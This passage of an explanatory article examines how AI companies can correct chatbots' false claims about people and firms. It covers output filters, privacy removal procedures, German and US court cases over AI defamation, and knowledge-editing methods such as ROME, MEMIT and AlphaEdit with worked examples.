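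Language models are good at such distinctions, so a company could use one to decide which answers to block. Ordinary software would first pick out the answers that contain a listed name. A second model would then compare each of these with the false claim on file and block only those that assert it, so most answers about other people with the same name would get through. Most answers mention nobody on the list, so the second model would rarely run, and the list could grow long without adding much computation.

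Some errors would remain, because the first step misses answers that identify Hood only as the mayor of Hepburn Shire, and the second model will sometimes misclassify a sentence. The second model also needs a complete sentence to classify, so ChatGPT would have to delay its answers slightly or delete text that the user had already seen.

A bigger problem is that the list contains only reported claims. This works when the model has a false belief, because it keeps repeating the same claim in similar forms. If the model is guessing, as it may have been about Schrems's birthday, the requester would have to find and report each new false claim.

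### Volokh's proposal: notice, then blocking

In *Large Libel Models?*, the US law professor Eugene Volokh (2023) argued for claim filters before most of these names came to light. The paper examines when American libel law should make AI companies liable for what their programs write. Under that law, a publisher can be liable even to public officials for falsehoods it publishes knowingly or recklessly. A company does not know in advance what its chatbot will invent about whom, but it does know about a specific false statement once someone has reported it.

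*Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a draft excerpt on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, uses the example of a man called R.R. An AI program had invented a federal prosecution of R.R. and supported it with made-up quotations attributed to real publications. R.R. would write to the company, and an employee could check with a news database and a search engine that the quotations did not exist. The company would then add the statement to a table, and software would check the model's answers against the table before users saw them. If the company failed to do this fairly promptly, it would be repeating a statement it knew to be false, or recklessly ignoring that it was. If it took reasonable steps, it would be safe from claims of knowing or reckless falsehood, though people might still sue for negligence.

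Volokh expects companies to object that such a filter can't be built, or that it would block too much and miss too much. He answers that the law would require only reasonable steps. If a company's model can pass a bar exam with a score near the top 10%, he argues, the company should have to prove that it can't check the model's output for one person's name next to an embezzlement conviction. This was a good answer in 2023, and it is stronger now because models are far more capable.

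The harm to R.R. comes mainly from people who look up his name in good faith, not from users who get around the filter with clever prompts. Someone who deliberately tricks the chatbot into repeating the accusation will probably know not to trust it.

Reading and checking complaints would cost money. Volokh compares the company to a New York Times reporter, who has to investigate when the subject of a story says it is false, even if such checks take up a lot of the newspaper's time in total. It also doesn't help the company that no employee wrote the statement, since bookshops can be liable for libellous books once they know what is in them. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models*, he also rejects the defence OpenAI tried on Hood, arguing that a disclaimer about possible errors does not make a company immune.

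Techdirt disagrees and would hold users responsible if they publish a chatbot's output without checking it. That works when the user is a journalist, but it does not help the bookkeeper if a potential client reads the answer and hires someone else without publishing anything.

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh says that perhaps the best argument for immunity is that a chatbot's answer is a useful first stab at a question. This counts against holding companies liable for every error, but much less against blocking a statement that someone has shown to be false, since keeping a known mistake doesn't make the answer more useful.

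He is inclined to exempt the company from investigating when the program accurately reports an accusation from a credible source, even if the person disputes it. The duty would therefore apply mainly to claims the program invented, for which a search finds no source.

That works for the bookkeeper if the model made up her conviction, but it works less well for someone like MacIsaac, because a search for his surname and the alleged crimes would find real articles about another man. An employee who spent five minutes on the complaint might conclude that the chatbot was right. Liars would also benefit, because a company that risks a lawsuit only when it refuses a request has a reason to grant doubtful ones. Finally, the proposal only requires silence, so a chatbot would not have to say that Hood was the whistleblower.

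### What the companies offer in 2026

It is unclear whether the name blocks still exist. Turley's name was apparently still blocked in April 2025, according to the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2025). Nobody seems to have published a test since, although anyone with a ChatGPT account could run one in a minute.

OpenAI now has a formal procedure for people who want to keep information about themselves out of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes how they can request this if the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. They do not need an account, but they have to send proof of identity, precise reasons, and links to chats in which the information appears. If a client saw the false claim and the bookkeeper cannot reproduce it, she may have no chat to link to.

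OpenAI weighs each request against freedom of expression and the public interest. The factors it considers include whether the person has a public role, how old and sensitive the information is, and whether it comes from an official source. It judges accuracy from the evidence the requester sends and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". Turley would find it hard to provide such evidence, because he would have to show that nobody ever accused him.

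The procedure leads to removal. OpenAI also invites requests for correction in its *Europe privacy policy* (2026) and *US privacy policy* (2026), and says it will consider them in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". It does not explain what its staff do when they grant a request. It advises requesters to specify whether the problem is a name, an email address, a phone number or a web address, which suggests that it can now suppress single items and not just whole names. All of these are fixed strings, whereas a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime can be worded in many ways.

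This is still more than OpenAI offered in the spring of 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form*, OpenAI warned on its new form that a request did not guarantee removal and said little about how it would decide.

Google gives less detail and does not describe how it makes corrections. In its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), it tells users of its Gemini chatbot that some privacy laws, including the GDPR, may give them the right to have inaccurate personal data in its answers corrected. They can apply through the help centre or choose "Report legal issue" in the menu below an answer. The second route is probably the easiest that any of the three companies offers, because the requester can use it as soon as she sees the error.

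Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, is the most open about the chance that a correction will fail. In its *Privacy Policy*, as of March 2026, the company promises "a reasonable effort" to correct false personal data in Claude's answers but warns that this may not always be possible because its models are so complex. On its help page, Anthropic asks requesters for their name and email address, screenshots or details of the answer, the prompt, and any web addresses involved. Like OpenAI, it does not link its training data to individuals.

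None of the three companies says on these pages how often it corrects a false answer. The closest figure is in OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), which covers users worldwide. OpenAI received 76,626 correction requests in 2024, completed 75,560 of them at least in part and took less than 72 hours on average. Most of these requests probably came from users who wanted to change details in their own accounts, rather than from people disputing statements like the one about Hood. OpenAI doesn't break the number down, but Schrems waited two months for a refusal, far longer than the average, and OpenAI gives failure to verify the account as an example of why it denies requests.

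The gap Ars Technica found in 2024 between ChatGPT and the API also exists in the companies' terms. OpenAI's privacy policies do not cover content it processes for API customers, and Anthropic says that when a business uses Claude in its own product, that business is the controller. If recruitment software ranked the bookkeeper last because of the invented conviction, she might never find out. If she did, she would probably have to send her request to the employer.

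## Court cases over false AI answers about people and firms

In a lawsuit, a judge decides whether an AI's answer was false and what the company must do about it, whereas OpenAI makes those decisions itself when someone fills in its form. A company that ignores the judge's ruling risks a fine. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishers in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. The publishers could not use the GDPR, which protects only natural persons, so they relied on a German right that protects a company's reputation.

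### How a bookshop became a scam

The judgment, LG München I (2026), concerns GeraMond and its parent company, a publishing house with twelve imprints that runs the online shop Verlagshaus24. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". On 20 January 2026 the suggested search produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, such as subscription traps and demands for money that customers had already paid, and advised readers what to do. Six days later another version added that the shop sent bills after phone calls that had never taken place.

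Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about a different company. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious firms the overviews named. Like Ashley MacIsaac, the publishers had apparently been blamed for someone else's misconduct.

On 2 February the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google by letter and email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and directed the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February a search still produced much the same overview. Google next wrote on 24 February, asking for more information.

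The overviews changed before the court ruled. New ones warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts. Google told the court that machine learning had revised the text and that the old version no longer appeared. The judgment gives no further detail, so it is unclear whether anyone at Google had acted on the complaint.

### Why the court treated the answer as Google's own words

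In *A German Ruling on AI Overviews*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. German courts have long treated search engines as "indirect interferers", which help to spread other people's statements and have to act only once they learn of an obvious violation. The Munich court instead treated Google as a "direct interferer", which makes the statement itself.

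The court reasoned that the AI had evaluated the search results and presented them in its own words and order, and that the overview contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The special treatment of search engines also made little sense here, because people can use the web without AI Overviews, and Google can check an overview against the pages behind it without contacting anyone. By contrast, people could find little on the web without a search engine, and its operator cannot investigate every page it lists.

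Google argued that users know AI text may be wrong and can follow the links. The court replied that speakers do not normally escape liability for a statement just because readers can check it. German courts apply the same rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the headline. The court added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link themselves.

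It also saw a gap in protection. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publishers might have had nobody to sue, because the websites had never made the false claims. The bookkeeper would be in the same position if a model had invented her conviction.

The court did not decide whether Google must check overviews before anyone complains. Even if the duty began only with a complaint, Google had received one by email and another through its own form, and still had not compared the overview with its sources. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that this part of the ruling may matter more to search companies than the question of whose words the overviews are. This part also resembles Volokh's proposal, although the Munich court did not require that the company know the statement to be false.

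Four days later, a Berlin court rejected a perfume company's claims over AI Overviews about cheaper imitations of its scents (LG Berlin II, 2026). According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the court found that every statement had a link to a matching search result, and that users would see the text as search information rather than Google's advertising. Trademark law and the law on reputation apply different tests, so the two rulings don't necessarily conflict. But Google could use the Berlin court's reasoning if an overview faithfully repeated a false newspaper article about the bookkeeper. The Munich court might still hold Google liable, since it did so when an overview turned complaints that may have come from customer reviews into statements of fact.

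### What the order forbids

Google may no longer claim that the publishers run scams, lure customers into subscription traps, have ties to the dubious firms or keep changing their names to avoid identification. The order covers several similar claims, and each breach can cost Google up to €250,000.

Google bore the burden of proof for most of the damaging factual claims, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough to meet it. On the supposed ties to other firms, the publishers submitted a sworn statement that Google could not rebut. The bookkeeper could presumably swear that she has no conviction. A fraudster would commit a crime by swearing the same, so a court has some protection against lying requesters that an online form lacks.

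The publishers lost on two points. They wanted the court to ban a claim that they worked with a particular debt collector. The court did not consider the claim harmful in itself, so the publishers had to show it was false, but their sworn statement did not mention it. They also objected to a statement that appeared in neither overview. The court said that readers might draw that conclusion themselves, but that it could not forbid them from doing so.

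Google argued that an order was unnecessary because the false text no longer appeared. The court disagreed because Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty attached and, by its own account, could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the claims again.

*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google announced it would appeal and described the case as about "specific and narrow errors". Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* (2026) lists the injunction as in force, and no ruling on the appeal seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The court based the interim order on sworn statements and documents, without a full trial.

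### Changing what the model reads

An AI Overview relies on retrieval, so what the model wrote about Verlagshaus24 depended on the passages Google's software gave it. The query contained the shop's name and the word "scam". Some of the passages were probably about the shop, including complaints from unhappy customers, and at least one was about another company's scam. Each passage may have been accurate, but the model received them together with a leading question and apparently attributed details about the other company to the shop.

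Chiang and Lee deliberately produced the same kind of mix-up using people who share a name. Such errors are not rare in practice either. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentions a study that found AI Overviews regularly contain facts their cited sources do not support.

Google could fix such an answer by excluding a source. If the model had not received the law firm's warning, it would have had no details about fake phone calls to copy. But people who look up the other company may need that warning, so Google would have to exclude it only when the question is about the publishers. Another page about the same scam could then take its place.

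Google could also add an accurate source. Requesters can do part of this themselves by publishing a page that denies any connection with the other firm, but this works only if the search software selects the page and the model uses it. Google could more dependably keep a short note for each successful requester and add it to the model's input whenever the requester's name comes up. As with a list of blocked claims, Google could store many of these notes without slowing the system much.

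The new overviews show that an answer can include this kind of clarification, although it is unclear from the judgment where the text came from. But a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm still mentions the two together, and a reader who had heard of neither may remember the association. The bookkeeper might prefer an answer about her work that does not mention fraud.

Lastly, Google could suppress the summary and show only the ordinary search results. Users would lose little, because they could still read the pages. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) considers what would happen if Google removed AI Overviews throughout Germany, and points out that a chatbot has no such fallback, because the generated answer is the whole service.

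None of these repairs changes the weights, because the model does not keep retrieved text after answering. If the model had learned in training to associate the bookkeeper with fraud, the old claim could return whenever search was off. The Munich error may have come entirely from how the model combined the pages, in which case the weights held no false belief about the publishers to correct. The judgment does not settle this, and the publishers could not test it because Google does not offer AI Overviews without search.

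### How far an order reaches to other wordings

The Munich order bans the claims "as shown below" and then reproduces the two overviews. Google's model writes a somewhat different text each time, so a ban on those exact words would be nearly useless. But under the core theory (*Kerntheorie*) in German law, an injunction also covers variations that preserve what is characteristic of the original violation, even when the order is limited to one specific form of it. The Federal Court of Justice explained this in BGH (2014), a copyright case over photographs.

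The order also applies however a user phrases the question. Google had objected that the publishers did not specify the search terms, but the court held that they did not need to. The court refused to limit the ban to Germany, because EU rules provide for other member states to recognise its judgments. It is less clear whether the ban covers Google's Gemini chatbot, since the order refers to AI Overviews in Google Search.

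An order covers only statements with the same core, and courts and litigants disagree about which statements those are. In LG Berlin (2019), a court had already banned one statement about a family. It confirmed a separate order against a related statement because the two did not have the same core. In BGH (2018), a case about true statements that invade someone's privacy, the Federal Court of Justice held that an order does not extend to statements that reveal different, less extensive information and are less intrusive.

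Suppose a German court had forbidden Google to claim that the bookkeeper was convicted of fraud in 2016. The table is a rough guess at how the core theory would apply to other answers.

| New answer | Does the order cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "A judge found her guilty of fraud in 2016" | Almost certainly | Same claim in other words |
| The same sentence in French | Probably | Translation does not change the claim |
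| "She has a criminal record for dishonesty" | Probably | Vaguer, but still a conviction |
| "Prosecutors once investigated her for fraud" | Doubtful | A different and less serious claim |
| "Clients should be careful with her" | Probably not | An opinion that only hints at a reason |

Similarly, a correction to a model generalises if it also holds when users reword or translate the question. But a judge compares the meaning of two sentences, whereas a change to the weights may work for one wording and fail for another with the same meaning. Nolte and colleagues' edit of GPT-J, for instance, did not carry over to a related question. A correction can also remove true statements that no judge would have banned. A filter in which a second model compares each answer with the banned claim is probably the closest technical equivalent of the core theory.

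A company that wants to obey such an order therefore has to test many wordings, each more than once, because the answers vary. Even a very good repair may fail occasionally. If one overview in a thousand still contained the claim and people ran the search 10,000 times, the claim would appear about ten times. German courts impose these fines only for breaches that are the company's fault, so Google would probably argue that it had done all it reasonably could. It is still unclear how much testing and filtering would satisfy a court.

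### The Hamburg order against Grok

Campact, a German campaigning organisation funded by private donations, obtained a court order against Elon Musk's xAI in September 2025. xAI's chatbot Grok answers users publicly on X, and on 6 August it had posted that Campact got a large share of its money from the federal government. LG Hamburg (2025) held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on Grok's account. The court found it irrelevant that an AI had written the statement, particularly since Grok described its answers as based on facts. xAI was given a chance to respond but filed nothing on whether the claim was true, and the post was still online when the court ruled.

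The order bans the underlined parts of one post and does not discuss other wordings Grok might use. But heise online's *LG Hamburg* describes it as a duty to ensure that Grok stops claiming taxpayers finance Campact, and the core theory would probably extend the ban that far.

The case illustrates a difference between stored text and a model. xAI could delete the post, as a newspaper website could delete an article, but to stop Grok from writing a similar one, it would have to change something in the system. When heise online tested Grok after the order, it correctly answered that Campact does not receive tax money. Asked about the order, it wrote that it adjusted its answers to comply with the law. These answers are weak evidence that xAI had fixed anything, because Grok may have found news reports about the case.

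### Walters v. OpenAI

OpenAI won the first US defamation case over ChatGPT to reach a decision. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by a gun rights group. ChatGPT accurately summarised passages he pasted in, but when he gave it only a link, it first replied that it could not open the page. He tried again, and it produced a false summary saying the group had accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling its money. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters.

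The example shows why retrieval helps. The model did well with the text in front of it and made up a story without it.

Riehl soon found that the claim was false and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI, and on 19 May 2025 a court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled against him without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what Riehl already knew. It also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent or had knowingly or recklessly published a falsehood, and it found that Walters had suffered no damage.

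Walters had not asked OpenAI for a correction before he sued, so the case does not test what a company must do once it knows about an error. The accusation is known only from Riehl's conversation, so there was also no recurring claim to remove. If Walters had won, OpenAI would have owed him money but would not necessarily have had to change the model. The ruling would help OpenAI less against someone like the bookkeeper if she had reported the false claim and then lost a client who believed it.

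### Starbuck against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, learned in August 2024 that Meta's chatbot had linked him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, in which he took no part. According to the suit he filed in April 2025, he asked Meta to retract the claim, find the cause and prevent similar errors. The suit alleges that Meta let the claim circulate for months and then removed his name from written answers altogether, but that false claims about the Capitol attack later returned in the chatbot's spoken answers.

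If so, Meta had used a name block in only one of the places where the model could produce the claim. Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, apologised publicly and conceded that the fix had not dealt with the underlying problem. This is one of the few cases in which a company has admitted that a correction was superficial.

Starbuck and Meta settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. This gave him a say in how Meta treats political topics generally, which few people who request a correction could hope for. No court decided whether Meta was liable or how it should have fixed the false answers.

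Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over its chatbot Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, and over later models. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports allegations that Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault against him, offered arguments for executing him and linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer. According to his complaint, he told Google about the link to Spencer in 2023, but the company failed to deal with the false statements, and another Google model, Gemma, produced false accusations of sexual assault in 2025. Google has said that most of the claims concern errors by Bard that it worked to fix in 2023.

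Whether the falsehood returned depends on how broadly one defines it. The accusation of sexual assault was a different claim from the reported link to Spencer, so a filter for that link would have missed the accusation.

On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google. She wrote that it opened "a new frontier for defamation law" but that ordinary rules were enough at this early stage, when the court does not yet decide whether the allegations are true. According to Claims Journal, she also let Starbuck pursue the theory that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its AI. His evidence includes what the chatbot told him.

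Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, describes this as a theory for proving actual malice, the American term for knowing or reckless falsehood. It is an odd theory for Starbuck to need, because he must ask the court to believe a chatbot about Google while arguing that it invents things about him. The judge thought it was too early to reject the theory, since nobody had yet obtained internal evidence from Google. Starbuck's complaints to the company look like better evidence of what it knew.

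Starbuck is asking for at least $15 million in damages. That sum would give Google a reason to prevent similar errors but would let the company choose how. Many American courts will forbid a defendant to repeat a statement after a trial has shown it to be defamatory, but rarely before, so quick interim orders like those Campact and the publishers obtained are hard to get in the United States. Anyone can also download Gemma's weights, so Google could correct the next version but could not recall the copies people already have.

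### Lawsuits as a way to get corrections

The German cases moved much faster than the data protection complaints. Campact got its order 48 days after Grok's post, and the publishers got theirs less than four months after their first letter. Schrems and Holmen are still waiting for decisions from regulators. But the overviews in the Munich case had already changed by the time the court ruled, so the order's main value was to make repeating the false claims expensive.

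American cases take longer. Walters waited almost two years and lost, and Starbuck needed nine months just to get past Google's attempt to have his case dismissed. But Starbuck can now seek internal documents and question employees under oath, which could show whether Google blocked phrases, adjusted retrieval or changed a model after he complained. The Munich publishers never found out what Google's "machine learning" had done. The slower American procedure may therefore be more useful for learning which corrections work, although a settlement can keep this information private.

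Legal costs are harder to compare. In Germany, court fees and recoverable lawyers' fees depend on the value of the dispute. The Hamburg court set that value at only €10,000, so a loser there would probably owe a few thousand euros. The perfume company lost its case in Berlin, which was valued at €150,000, and had to pay the costs. In the United States, each side usually pays its own lawyers, and a case that lasts years can cost far more than a private person could recover. Brian Hood dropped his case in Australia partly because of the expense.

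The plaintiffs are an unusual group: a publishing house, a campaigning organisation, a radio host and an activist with a large following. They noticed the errors and could find lawyers. AI companies also have more reason to respond to them than to a bookkeeper, whose threat to sue they may not believe.

Courts could not handle corrections at scale, since every claim takes a lawyer and several hours of a judge's time. But one lawsuit can give later correction requests more weight. If the Munich ruling survives the appeal, a German requester could write to Google, cite the duty to compare an overview with its sources, and expect someone to do it without a lawsuit. Google might instead find it cheaper to suppress the summary for anyone who complains. That would satisfy an order like the one in Munich, which forbids the false claims but does not require a true account of the publishers.

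## Editing one fact inside a model's weights

Imagine an architect called Eva Brandl who was born in Graz, but a chatbot says she was born in Linz. Hers is about the easiest correction request a company could receive, because it concerns one fact, the true answer is a single word, and she has a birth certificate to prove it. If the error comes from the model's weights, the company could try knowledge editing, a small calculated change to those weights.

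Most current methods build on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). These methods keep ROME's basic idea and so inherit some of its problems. Meng and colleagues meant ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts and warned that it was not a practical way to change many of them.

### Finding where a name triggers a fact

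A language model represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers, called a vector, and updates these vectors in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information between words, and a feed-forward part, which works on each word separately.

To find out where a model's facts come from, Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every vector while it answered "Seattle". They then added random noise to the name "Space Needle", so that the model would probably get the answer wrong. Finally, they repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one of the original vectors. If the probability of "Seattle" rose again, the restored vector carried much of the fact.

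Across 1,000 facts, two places stood out. One was the end of the prompt in the last layers, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there. The other was the last fragment of the subject's name in the middle layers, where the feed-forward part mattered much more than attention (its effect peaked at 6.6 percentage points, against 1.6 for attention). So when GPT-2 XL processes "Eva Brandl was born in", it probably retrieves most of what it associates with her at the end of her surname, before it reaches the word "born".

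### Changing the matrix

The feed-forward part ends in a matrix $W$, a table of numbers that turns one vector into another. ROME treats $W$ as a store of facts. It maps a key, the vector $k$ that represents the subject, to a value, the vector $v$ that holds the information the model retrieves about that subject. The edit takes three steps.

The software first computes Brandl's key by running the model on her name after each of 50 short random openings and averaging the vectors the matrix receives at the end of the name.

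Next it searches for a value, $v^*$, that would make the model complete "Eva Brandl was born in" with "Graz" if $v^*$ replaced the matrix's output. The search also penalises values that change how the model continues "Eva Brandl is a", so that the model still describes her as an architect.

The last step changes $W$ so that $k$ returns $v^*$:

$$W' = W + L\,(C^{-1}k)^{\mathsf T}, \qquad L = \frac{v^* - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^{\mathsf T}\,k}$$

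Here $W'$ is the edited matrix. $Wk$ is what the old matrix returned for Brandl, so $v^* - Wk$ is the correction needed. The symbol $\mathsf T$ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that $L$ times the row gives a matrix of the same size as $W$. $C$ summarises the keys that turn up in ordinary text. To estimate it, the software collects many keys from Wikipedia articles, forms the matrix $kk^{\mathsf T}$ for each and adds these matrices up. The inverse, $C^{-1}$, steers the change away from directions that common keys use. The denominator is a number that scales the change so that $W'k$ is exactly $v^*$. Among all the matrices that return $v^*$ for $k$, this one changes the outputs for the sampled keys least.

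### A worked example with two numbers

A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 numbers, but two are enough to illustrate the edit. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Let Brandl's key be $k = (1, 0)$ and the new value be $v^* = (0, 1)$.

The old output is $Wk = (1, 0)$, so the correction is $(0,1) - (1,0) = (-1, 1)$. Because $C$ is the identity, $C^{-1}k$ is just $k$, and the denominator is $1$. So $L = (-1, 1)$ and

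$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$, as it should. For any other key $x$, the output changes by

$$W'x - Wx = L\,\big((C^{-1}k)^{\mathsf T}x\big)$$

The expression in the large brackets is a number that measures how much $x$ overlaps with Brandl's key. For the unrelated key $(0, 1)$, the overlap is zero, so the output stays at $(0, 1)$. For the similar key $(0.8, 0.6)$, the overlap is 0.8, so it gets four fifths of the correction meant for Brandl, and its output moves from $(0.8, 0.6)$ to $(0, 1.4)$.

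If that second key belongs to a dentist called Eva Brandt, the model may now give Graz as her birthplace too, or give another wrong answer. Nobody asked for this change, and Brandt has no reason to check for it.

### Who else the edit affects

A person with exactly the same name is worse off than the dentist. ROME computes the key from the name, placed after random opening text, and does not use the requester's year of birth or employer, so the edit affects every Eva Brandl. A prompt that begins with "the Bremen lawyer Eva Brandl" would shift the key somewhat, but perhaps not enough to avoid the edit.

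The standard test of such side effects is CounterFact, a set of 21,919 facts that Meng and colleagues built for ROME. For each fact, the software inserts a false replacement, then tests the original prompt, reworded versions of it, and prompts about "neighbours", other subjects for which the old answer is true. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. When ROME edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, one fact at a time, it succeeded on 99.9% of the original prompts and 99.1% of the reworded ones. For neighbours, the old answer remained more probable than the new one in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before any edit.

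A loss of four points is small, but the neighbours in Brandl's case would be other people born in Linz, so the company would learn little from the test about people with similar names. *Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Liu and colleagues took 2,000 CounterFact facts and added random noise to the model's representation of the name, the relation (such as "was born in") or the whole prompt. This produced inputs that are close to the edited facts but match no real sentence. They then scored how similar the model's final internal vectors were before and after editing, with 100 meaning no change. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 54, and two newer methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, scored 65 and 68. A changed vector may not lead to a wrong answer, but editing a fact clearly changes how the model represents nearby inputs more than the usual tests suggest.

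The edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. So Brandl may still appear on the list if someone asks for architects from Linz. This would matter more for the bookkeeper than for Brandl, because a client could ask who in Ghent has a fraud conviction without typing her name.

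A successful edit can produce new errors. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, and the model then described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. If a model were edited to record that Brandl comes from Graz, it might similarly invent a school for her there.

In rare cases, one edit ruins the whole model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reproduced such a case by editing a model to place China in Antarctica. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. This happens when the subject is a single word fragment at the start of the prompt, which seems more likely for a company with a short name than for a person. The denominator in the edit formula was off by a factor of about a thousand, so software could catch the problem before the company released the model.

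### Thousands of corrections at once

ROME's edits on GPT-J began to degrade once it had inserted 32 facts in turn. For larger numbers, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which calculates one change for a whole batch:

$$\Delta = R\,K^{\mathsf T}\,(C_0 + K K^{\mathsf T})^{-1}$$

$\Delta$ is the matrix added to $W$. The columns of $K$ are the keys of all the requesters, and the columns of $R$ are the corresponding corrections. $C_0$ is ROME's $C$ multiplied by a factor that sets how strongly the method protects old knowledge. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J), so each layer changes less.

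According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between the two methods is that ROME requires the new key to return exactly the new value, while MEMIT only minimizes the total error across new and old facts. This looser goal allows a direct solution for many facts at once, but a single requester's correction may come out slightly wrong.

MEMIT inserted 10,000 false CounterFact facts into GPT-J in one batch. Afterwards, the model rated the new answer as more likely than the old one on 99% of the original prompts and 89% of the reworded ones. The score on prompts about similar subjects, which the edits should not have affected, fell from 84% to 74%. Results on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, were almost as good. These are the most encouraging early results for a company that wants to handle correction requests in bulk.

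MEMIT accepts a batch only if no two requests give different answers for the same subject and relation. In the experiments, Meng and colleagues removed such conflicts. Among real requests, some conflicts would come from people who share a name and are all telling the truth. If one Eva Brandl asks for Graz and another for Salzburg, the company has to drop one request or find a longer description that distinguishes the two women.

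The tests also show that editing works whether or not the new claim is true. CounterFact consists of deliberately false replacements, and the methods insert them very well. An edit requested by a convicted fraudster would work as well as Brandl's, so the company has to do all its checking beforehand.

### Restricting the direction of the change

MEMIT weighs new facts against old ones, and when the two pull in different directions, it gives up a little of each. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead tries to rule out damage to old facts. It takes the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and looks for directions that these keys hardly use, which together form what mathematicians call the null space. It then allows the edit to respond only to those directions. If $K_0$ holds the protected keys and $P$ is the matrix that keeps only the allowed directions, then

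$$(W + \Delta P)\,K_0 = W K_0$$

and the model's output for every protected key stays as it was.

The two-number example shows both the benefit and the drawback. Suppose the company wants to protect the dentist's key, $(0.8, 0.6)$. The edit must then respond only to the direction at right angles to it, $(0.6, -0.8)$. Brandl's key, $(1, 0)$, has a component of 0.6 in that direction, so the correction has to be $1/0.6$, or about 1.67, times as large. The dentist's output no longer moves, but the output for the unrelated key $(0, 1)$, which ROME did not change, moves to about $(1.33, -0.33)$. AlphaEdit would make a somewhat smaller change, since it also penalises large ones, and a real layer has thousands of directions available. Still, the guarantee covers only the keys in the sample. Those come from Wikipedia, which is unlikely to have an article on a dentist in Bremen, so the dentist's key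 would probably not be covered.

The guarantee is approximate even for the sampled keys. Real keys use nearly every direction a little, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free if the keys use it less than a chosen threshold. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that each edit therefore still affects protected knowledge, and that these effects add up over successive edits.

AlphaEdit also calculates the free directions only once, at the start, so later edits can disturb earlier ones. The method includes a penalty that is meant to prevent this, but the penalty makes it increasingly harder to add new facts. *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) recalculates the free directions after each edit, removing those that the latest correction used. Lyu and colleagues inserted 2,000 facts one by one into Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and then retested the first 100. Accuracy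 on those facts had fallen by 53% with AlphaEdit and by 2% with EvoEdit.

Under AlphaEdit, Brandl might find in January that the chatbot's answer is now Graz, then lose that correction by June because of other people's requests. EvoEdit avoids most of this loss, but every edit uses some of the free space in a layer. That space should eventually run out because a layer has a limited number of directions, although 10,000 edits did not exhaust it in Lyu and colleagues' tests.

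### How many edits a model can take

Correction requests arrive over months and years, so a company that acts on each one promptly has to edit the same model repeatedly. The table gives results on CounterFact. Except in the last row, the edits were made in successive groups, each of 100 edits where the papers give a size. Each score is the percentage of prompts on which the desired answer was more probable than the alternative, so a broken model that picks at random scores about 50.

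| Method and model | Edits | Original prompt | Reworded prompt | Neighbours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, Llama-3-8B | 0 | 8 | 11 | 89 | Fang and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B | 2,000 | 99 | 94 | 68 | Fang and colleagues |
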